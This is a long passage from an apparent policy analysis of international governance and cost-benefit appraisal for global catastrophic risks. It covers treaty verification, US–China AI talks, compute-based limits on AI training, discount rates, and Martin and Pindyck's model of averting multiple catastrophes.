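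The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors since it came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

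The Chemical Weapons Convention has a staff of about 500 and an annual budget of about €70 million, according to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024). The Biological Weapons Convention had a staff of three at the time. Chemical inspectors confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the convention. Inspectors would probably find biological weapons harder to detect, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, but even a modest chance of detection would be better than none.

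Hotlines require much less trust. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

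Export controls don't need the consent of the state they restrict. Nuclear suppliers began coordinating theirs after India tested a bomb in 1974 using technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The controls slowed other programmes, but Pakistan still built a bomb with the help of stolen designs and smuggled parts. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the most powerful chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, and that new American rules also cover renting chips in overseas data centres. These controls may slow China's progress, but they give it a reason to make its own chips and distrust American proposals for limits on AI.

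In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an "emergency platform", a set of rules for bringing governments, UN agencies and companies together in any global shock. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024, asked only for ways to strengthen the response to such shocks within existing powers. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, officials should draft the rules beforehand, because they will have little time during the crisis.

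### Where the gaps are

Rhodes and Kemp mapped the international arrangements for risks that could kill at least 10% of humanity. For each hazard they gathered the main treaties, organisations and expert networks, then judged what these covered and what they left out. They did the work in 2019. These are some of their findings:

| Hazard | What arrangements cover | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Detection, warning, planning a deflection | Preparing for an impact |
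| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | A broad range of natural, accidental and deliberate threats | No verification for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Nuclear war | Many aspects of prevention | Response and recovery |
| Climate change | Emissions and adaptation | Extreme warming and tipping points |
| Supervolcanoes | Sharing research and observations | No global body in charge; little preparation |
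| AI | Voluntary principles and expert groups | No international law on the most capable systems |

Rhodes and Kemp also found that no central body foresees global catastrophes or coordinates the response to them. For most hazards, response and recovery fall to general disaster agencies, which concentrate on ordinary natural disasters. Supervolcanoes are the most neglected of the natural hazards the chapter maps. It puts super-eruptions at about one every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one every several hundred thousand years, yet governments have cooperated more on asteroids.

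The map identifies missing institutions, but it doesn't estimate how much risk a new one would remove. Some of its AI entries are also out of date. For example, the Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, although the treaty lets states exempt national security.

### Which type of problem AI is

AI fits several of Barrett's types. Racing is a problem of mutual restraint. Misuse is mainly a weakest-link problem, because criminals can download a dangerous model from any country that allows its release. Preventing accidents depends on the least careful developer, but finding better safety methods is closer to a single best effort, since one laboratory can publish a method for everyone to use.

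For now, governments should treat AI mainly as a problem of mutual restraint. A developer that fears losing a race has less time to test its models and more reason to release them, which makes accidents and misuse more likely. Only a few countries have leading developers, with the United States and China well ahead, so an agreement could start with a small group. This concentration may not last, because Casper estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by only about six months. A deal between two governments would therefore have to bring in others before the technology spread.

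### The American and Chinese talks

The American and Chinese governments have been trying to discuss AI accidents since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to American export controls. That November, the two sides agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

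In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first formal AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese news report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (华尔街见闻). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost the same, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

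Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

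Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement is a statement of intent until the governments define a "military decision" and a way to check who made it.

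The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from 聯合新聞網, says the United States and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. The dialogue's results were not widely known by early December. The two countries' armed forces met separately in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress is slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

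Setting up a channel for governments to warn each other about AI incidents is a coordination problem, so it should be easier to agree on than limits on AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, so if an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital, the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government. Companies and governments may also delay warnings that would reveal what their systems can do.

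In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for states to talk regularly before an emergency. The balloon episode supports their view, since a phone line was already in place when that crisis began.

### Proposals for verified limits

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect and restrict AI projects above a certain capability or amount of computing. The same year, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check large training runs. Each chip would save occasional snapshots of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent large training runs on undeclared chips.

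Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few chips. If a state used 2% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

This is true whether the state has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But the sample is useless if the forbidden run uses chips the state never declared.

Hiding a very large AI training run would be difficult. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. To reach the American legal threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s. With cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much as about 35,000 American homes. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing.

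In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. The draft would also put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. A low limit leaves a margin in case training methods improve, but it is harder to verify, because a run of 10^24 operations would need only about 320 chips, which could fit in an ordinary office building.

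Sceptics are right that limits on AI development cannot be verified for small projects or improvements in software, which inspectors could miss entirely. Their objection is weaker for the largest training runs, because inspectors need only make the risk of detection high enough to deter cheating. But a government that expects permanent military dominance from winning the AI race would accept a high risk.

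Enforcement is harder to defend than verification. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States still left it in 2018. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to states that broke it or didn't join, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. This would work only while they controlled the chip supply, and China is building its own chip industry. Some strategists would instead rely on threats to sabotage a rival's AI project, but sabotage could start a war.

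The third objection is that honest states would fall behind those that cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, grew after the United States had given up its own. States can reduce this danger by setting the limit well below the point where a system becomes decisive, so that a cheat would still need many months to reach that point and the others would have time to respond.

A cheat's advantage also shrinks if the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it. In the earlier example, suppose that a state racing alone has a chance q of causing a catastrophe that costs each side 20 points. The cheat can then expect:

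4 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 4 − 24q

If q is above about 4%, cheating earns a state fewer points than the 3 it gets for restraint, even without inspectors. A shared belief that the danger was that large could therefore partly replace verification. Exchanging test results might help create that belief, which makes the dialogue more valuable than its modest agenda suggests.

Neither government is close to accepting verified limits. At the Shenzhen summit Trump described AI as "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. But governments could develop and test the inspection methods now. They built most of the nuclear test monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to come into force.

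## What a lower chance of catastrophe is worth

Inspectors, vaccine factories and space telescopes compete with schools and hospitals for public money, so a finance ministry will want to know what a small cut in the chance of a global catastrophe is worth before it pays for one. Shulman and Thornley work this out with the method American officials already use for road safety, counting only the benefits to Americans.

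### The case for spending more

They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of fewer than 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%, which is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

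They then propose a ten-year package of measures. Most of the money would go towards reducing pandemic risk: protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory that would search waterways and sewage for signs of new pathogens. Smaller sums would strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, reduce nuclear risks (for instance by taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert) and pay for research on AI safety and governance. The costs add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85% to 1.75%.

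To put a dollar value on that cut, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount per death averted implied by what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. American agencies infer such figures mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

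Shulman and Thornley take the lowest figure. They also assume that the government pays all the costs immediately, that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, and that a benefit loses 7% of its value for each year of waiting. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055:

330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 deaths averted

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

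$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Americans alive today would receive roughly 80% of it, or $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting future generations. The two researchers think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

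### If the risk is ten times lower

Suppose that the risk is really 0.185% per decade and that the package removes the same share of it as before. The benefit then falls by a factor of ten:

| | Cautious assumptions | Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit at their estimate of the risk | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
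| Benefit if the risk is ten times lower | $65 billion | $805 billion |
| Benefit per dollar if the risk is ten times lower | $0.16 | $2.01 |

Under cautious assumptions, the package's benefits now fall far short of its cost, but under the preferred assumptions they are still about twice its cost. A government that accepts the lower risk estimate therefore still needs to judge how much the package would achieve before deciding whether it is worthwhile.

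The lower figure, which corresponds to about 1.8% per century, is possible but near the bottom of the plausible range. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity. The death of 5 billion people lies between the two in severity, so their forecasts imply a chance of between about 1.3% and 11% per century.

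Ord's estimates also don't quite fit this calculation. The AI and pandemic figures cover only existential catastrophes, so they leave out disasters that kill 5 billion people but from which humanity recovers. The nuclear figure is too high if some full-scale wars would kill fewer than 5 billion. Leaving out nuclear war lowers the total only from 17% to about 13%. The total depends far more on AI, the most speculative of the three estimates, and much of that risk may come after the next ten years.

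The assumed effect of the spending has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The exercise makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

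It helps to split the package up. On their cautious assumptions, each part would have to prevent a catastrophe with at least this probability to be worth its cost:

| Measure | Cost over ten years | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Federal biodefence programmes | $176.4 billion | 1 in 3,700 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 1 in 5,300 |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
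| Nuclear measures | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 1 in 810,000 |

The cheap measures would still be worth their cost if the risk were much lower. On Ord's figures, the AI programme would be worth its cost if it removed about 1/700 of the AI risk over the decade. If that risk is ten times lower, the programme would have to remove about 1/70 of it, which is still a modest reduction.

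The pandemic measures are expensive, but they have a second justification that doesn't depend on an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, its annual chance is 1%, and lowering that to 0.8% would be worth:

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

The pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year. Their benefits would therefore exceed their cost even if no pandemic ever killed billions, though only slightly if the measures removed just a fifth of the risk.

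### A price drawn from everyday risks

The usual figure for the value of a life, $7 million, is based on the extra pay workers accept for a small risk of death on the job. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid the collapse of civilisation, and the usual figure can't be scaled up to estimate it. Valuing 330 million Americans at $7 million each gives about $2,300 trillion, which is more than ten times what American households own and therefore more than they could pay.

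Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to a small change in risk. Their package would cut each person's risk of dying by about 1 in 18,000 a year, less than the 1 in 10,000 that researchers often ask people to price. It would cost each American about $121 a year for ten years, compared with the $385 a year that a $7 million value of a statistical life implies they would pay. The method is reasonable for a change of this size, but it would be a poor way to value a policy that cut the risk from 50% to zero.

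The estimate could still be too low or too high. The EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer tends to be more unpleasant, and the same reasoning would apply to starvation in a nuclear winter. A worker who risks a fall from a roof also expects family and country to survive, so the wage doesn't reflect the loss of either. The estimate could be too high because the buyer of a smoke alarm gets a device that demonstrably works, while taxpayers might pay less for a reduction in risk that nobody can verify.

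Health economists often use another measure, the value of a year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, a cautious estimate of the package's benefit is $412 billion, barely above its cost. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the estimate would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth, although the benefits of the cheaper parts could still exceed their costs.

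### What longtermism would fund differently

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, gives a much stronger reason to prevent extinction. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, even a tiny cut in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley object that a democracy could not sustain such a policy, because voters would soon remove a government that followed it. That government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might also cut pensions and medical care to find the money.

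They want longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. The two policies would agree on much of the spending:

| Spending | Cost-benefit policy | Strong longtermist policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI and pandemic measures that save lives cheaply | Funds them | Funds them |
| AI and pandemic measures that cost more than they save | Rejects them | Funds many of them |
| Preventing nuclear war | High priority, because a war could kill billions | Lower priority, because people would probably recover |
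| Refuges for a few survivors | Funds only what citizens will pay for on moral grounds | Funds them heavily |

Refuges score badly on lives saved, but many people care about what happens after they die, and officials can count what people would pay for humanity's long-term survival. The US Justice Department set a precedent when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

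Whether they would is uncertain. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. This suggests that campaigning could raise support for refuges, but also that people's answers are unstable and therefore a weak basis for a budget.

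Shulman and Thornley also claim that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. They argue that the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and that further spending achieves steadily less, partly because measures overlap. This is plausible while governments spend so little, but Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with a diagram that isn't to scale and don't estimate the gap between the two policies. The claim is weakest for refuges, which might determine whether humanity recovers from a catastrophe or goes extinct.

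### When the expected loss has no limit

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that under some conditions a cost-benefit calculation about catastrophe has no finite answer, a result he called the dismal theorem.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1 in 100 chance, which makes an expected loss of $10 billion. Now add the chance of a loss ten times as large, then a hundred times as large, and so on. If each step cuts the probability to a twentieth, the expected losses shrink and the total stays finite:

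$10 billion + $5 billion + $2.5 billion + … = $20 billion

If each step cuts the probability only to a fifth, they grow:

$10 billion + $20 billion + $40 billion + … = no limit

Monetary losses have a limit, because the world has only so much to lose. But Weitzman was measuring welfare, in which a dollar matters more to a poorer person. On one common assumption, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of what it was. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit.

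He also assumed that economists have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited record, and can't rule out a much wider spread than the record shows. Once they allow for that, the probability of outcomes falls too slowly as they get more extreme to offset the rising value of a dollar. The theorem then implies that people today should give up almost everything they have for slightly more security in the future.

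Weitzman didn't recommend this. He accepted that the answer becomes finite if there is a limit on how bad things can get, such as a finite value for the survival of civilisation. But he worried that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, and that nobody knows where it should be.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions. Its assumption about welfare implies that a society would pay any price to remove even the tiniest chance of ruin, which no society does. The theorem also requires that extreme outcomes be likely enough and that people be unable to learn about the danger and act in time. Nordhaus did not find good evidence that climate change meets all these conditions.

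Nordhaus is right that the infinite answer comes from the assumptions and gives no guidance on spending. Shulman and Thornley's sum avoids it by giving a finite value to each of a finite number of people. But Weitzman's warning about the rarest outcomes still applies. Planners who leave out the most extreme cases because they are unlikely may be leaving out most of the expected loss. In the second series above, a ministry that ignores losses of more than $10 trillion counts an expected loss of $30 billion, while one that includes losses of up to $1,000 trillion counts $150 billion.

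### Discounting

Officials discount future benefits because money invested today would grow, and because people prefer to have good things sooner. The present value of a benefit B that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r, is B / (1 + r)^t. For a benefit of $1 trillion, the choice between 7% and 2% has these effects:

| The benefit arrives in | Present value at 7% | Present value at 2% | Ratio |
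|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $508 billion | $820 billion | 1.6 |
| 100 years | $1.2 billion | $138 billion | 120 |

The discount rate matters only moderately for a ten-year package, but it can determine whether a refuge that survivors might need in a century is worth building.

Economists disagree about the right discount rate. When the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed 1.7% in 2023, one of its eight peer reviewers thought the figure was falsely precise and drew on years when central banks had held interest rates unusually low. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) suggests that a 3% rate might be easier to defend, with 2% as the lower value and 4% or 5% as the upper.

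The British Treasury builds its rate from four parts, as HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* explains:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

Here δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. L is an adjustment for catastrophic risk. The Treasury applies lower rates to the later years of projects that last more than 30 years.

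HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a 1% probability of catastrophic risk. If this is an annual chance, it is about five times Shulman and Thornley's figure and adds up to a 63% chance over a century. But the Treasury's term is broader, since it also covers events that merely wipe out a project's returns. The terms of reference for the 2026 review included the question of whether L still accounts correctly for these risks.

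L lowers the value of future benefits because a disaster might destroy them. A programme that makes that disaster less likely therefore raises the value of every other long-term project. An appraisal that uses the same L with and without the programme leaves this benefit out.

### Choosing by the worst case

Some people would give up on probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule known as maximin. Suppose a ministry can ban a technology, at a certain cost of $50 billion, or allow it and risk a $10 trillion disaster. Maximin favours the ban however unlikely the disaster is. Expected loss favours it only if the chance of disaster is above:

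$50 billion / $10 trillion = 0.5%

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is usually a mistake. Someone who followed it consistently would never cross a road. He defends it only when officials can't assign probabilities, one option's worst outcome is catastrophic and far worse than those of the alternatives, and avoiding that outcome doesn't cost too much or create dangers of the same size.

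The ministry in the example might qualify for maximin if its advisers put the chance of disaster anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, but it may not need the rule. If it gives those two extremes equal weight, the average is about 5%, ten times the break-even figure, so minimising expected loss also favours the ban. Maximin changes the decision only when officials have no idea how to weigh the estimates, which is rare once they have asked forecasters.

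The rule is also useless when every option has a terrible worst case. A ban on the most capable AI might prevent a loss of control but also delay a vaccine against an engineered pandemic. Officials then have to go back to estimating how likely each disaster is.

### Strict limits for physics experiments

The limit of 1 in 10^15 a year that Kent proposed is a different kind of rule, a maximum acceptable probability for experiments that might endanger everyone. It extends a British standard for radioactive waste, under which operators had to keep reducing the danger until the people most at risk had less than a 1 in a million chance of serious harm each year. A typical accident of this kind would kill about five people, so the standard tolerates an expected loss of 0.000005 deaths a year. For a disaster that would kill all 6 billion people then alive, the same expected loss allows an annual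 probability of:

0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10^15

Counting future generations makes the limit even stricter. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. That is 10 million times the present population, so Kent's limit falls to 1 in 10^22.

Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the risk from the Brookhaven collider was equivalent to an expected loss of 120 deaths. One physicist called it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population, but Kent replies that a government would surely have refused permission if the collider had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Most people dislike large gambles, so a small chance of killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable as a certain loss with the same expected deaths.

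In a cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, 120 deaths at $7 million each come to $840 million, which an experiment of high enough scientific value could outweigh. Kent accepts that benefits might justify a risk that isn't negligible. But the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible, and no benefit can support that claim.

Some officials at the laboratories considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid impact, which is about 1 in a billion a year. Kent finds this unconvincing, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself on the grounds that everybody dies eventually. Governments can also reduce the asteroid risk, so it isn't a fixed standard for judging other risks.

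A strict limit makes sense for a collider because the experiment can wait while theorists check the danger, and the delay does little harm. As a general rule, it would be unworkable. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38% by 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is tens of billions of times Kent's looser limit. Applying that limit to AI would amount to a ban. Governments could more easily adopt Kent's advice on procedure, which is to agree on the acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment and to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

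### What official rules require

A 1993 executive order still requires US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their regulations, including those that are hard to quantify (McCabe, 2026, *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). OMB's Circular A-4 explains how to do this. The 2003 version directed agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%, focus on effects on Americans, and report effects on other countries separately.

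OMB replaced it in November 2023. National Law Review reports that the new version dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2% for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects after 2163. It also gave agencies more freedom to count benefits abroad. Both changes would have favoured measures against global catastrophes, especially measures with distant benefits.

The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text, as the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) shows. OMB rescinded the revision in February. EDGI, an environmental advocacy group, objects in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for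 Climate Policy* (2025) that a federal law requires peer review of such guidance and that, nearly ten months later, OMB had not asked for any.

The return to the 2003 rules only slightly weakens Shulman and Thornley's main argument, because their cautious calculation already uses the 7% rate and counts only Americans, but it weakens the case for refuges much more. The circular covers regulations, whereas most of Shulman and Thornley's package is public spending, which Congress can approve or refuse without a cost-benefit test. The discount rates that OMB (2026) issued in March under another circular, A-94, don't cover this spending either, because they exclude cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

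British appraisal rules do cover spending. In its guide, the Green Book, the Treasury tells departments to compare the costs, benefits and risks of different options. The February 2026 edition puts more emphasis on local objectives and long-term change but keeps the underlying method, according to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. British officials value preventing a death at around £2 million, far below the American figure, so the same cut in risk justifies much less spending per person.

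American practice has recently become less favourable to counting uncertain benefits. In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two major air pollutants. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency did so because such figures had suggested more certainty than was warranted. It adds that Congress told the agency to set many clean-air standards without weighing costs against health benefits in monetary terms, so the change doesn't remove those standards.

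McCabe, a former EPA official, warns that decision-makers now have no clear way to compare the costs of a rule with its benefits. The precedent is worse for catastrophic risks, because researchers have studied the health effects of air pollution for decades and their estimates are far firmer than any for nuclear winter or AI. If an agency leaves out every benefit that it can't measure confidently, its analysis will give no value to preventing a global catastrophe. Publishing a range, as Shulman and Thornley do with their cautious and preferred figures, would show the uncertainty without setting the benefit to zero.

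## Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Cost-benefit analysis normally tests each measure alone and accepts it if its benefits exceed its costs. This works for a bridge because one bridge doesn't change how rich a country is, but averting a global catastrophe might. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can do too much if it accepts every large measure that passes the test. With extinction risks, a government can make the opposite mistake and reject measures that would be worth taking together.

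### Two catastrophes, each worth averting

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless the government averts them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the future date.

As in Weitzman's calculation, a dollar matters more to a poorer person. How much more depends on risk aversion, n. If n = 2, a consumption of C gives a welfare of −1/C. Without discounting, total welfare over the two dates is:

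Avert neither: −(1 + 4) = −5

Avert one: −(1 + 2) / 0.65 = −4.62

Avert both: −(1 + 1) / 0.65² = −4.73

Averting exactly one catastrophe gives the least negative number, which is the best result, so the government should do that even though the two are identical and each passes the ordinary test. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe, which is more than the 35% cost. But the 40% assumes that the other catastrophe still happens, and people who expect one disaster to make them poor will give up more to avoid a second. Once the government has averted the first, society would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the cost.

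### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random, can happen repeatedly, and permanently reduce consumption by a random share. Suppose society would give up a share w of its consumption for ever to avert one kind of catastrophe, and that doing so costs a share t for ever. Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into units of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−n) − 1

K = (1 − t)^(1−n) − 1

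K is the proportion by which welfare worsens when consumption falls by t, and B is the largest such worsening that society would accept in exchange for averting the catastrophe. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score:

Score = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

The Bs add because of how the model measures welfare, which is proportional to −1/D if the government does nothing. D depends on the discount rate and economic growth, and each kind of catastrophe subtracts a fixed amount from it. Averting a catastrophe restores that amount, whatever the government does about the others. B is that amount as a share of the original D, so averting several catastrophes multiplies D by 1 plus the sum of their Bs. The costs multiply because each payment takes a share of the consumption left after the earlier ones. Two payments of 12% leave 0.88 × 0.88, or 77%,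 of consumption.

Doing nothing scores 1. When n = 2, a score of 1.2 is as good as having 20% more consumption for ever. Adding another catastrophe to the set raises the score only if:

B / K > 1 + sum of the Bs already in the set

For the first catastrophe this hurdle is 1, which is the ordinary cost-benefit test. It rises with every catastrophe the government averts.

For seven identical catastrophes with n = 2, w = 20% and t = 12%, B is 0.25, K is 0.136, and B/K is 1.83.

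| Number averted | Consumption given up | Score | Hurdle for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.100 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.162 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.193 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.199 | 2 |
| 5 | 47% | 1.187 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 54% | 1.161 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 59% | 1.124 | – |

The government should avert four of the seven catastrophes, which would take 40% of consumption. Averting all seven would take 59% and leave people worse off than averting four, though still better off than averting none.

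When the catastrophes differ, a government can't find the best plan by starting with the best single measure and working down. Suppose averting a large catastrophe costs a third of consumption, and society would give up half to avert it. Averting either of two smaller ones costs a fifth, and society would give up 37.5%. If the government could avert only one, it should choose the large one, which scores 1.33, while either smaller one scores 1.28. But the best plan overall is to avert both smaller ones and accept the large one. That plan scores 1.41, compared with 1.37 for averting all three.

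To be sure of the best plan, an official may therefore have to compare every combination. Seven catastrophes have 128 combinations, which a computer can check instantly, but the 87 risks in the British register have about 10^26. Martin and Pindyck prove rules that eliminate some combinations. For example, a government should never avert a catastrophe if the cost exceeds the benefit, and if it averts one catastrophe, it should also avert any other that has a higher benefit and a lower cost.

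The right choice depends heavily on risk aversion, n. When n = 1, the ordinary test gives the right answer for every catastrophe. If n is high enough, the government should avert only one catastrophe.

### Small measures

Small measures avoid the problem only if there are few of them. Suppose a country faces many minor catastrophes, and averting each one brings a benefit worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. The country should avert 17 of them if n = 2 but only 6 if n = 4. Many small catastrophes can also crowd out a large one. If n = 4 and averting each small catastrophe brings a benefit of 1% and costs 0.5%, a large catastrophe that costs 5% to avert is worth averting only if society would give up more than about 8.7% of consumption to avert it.

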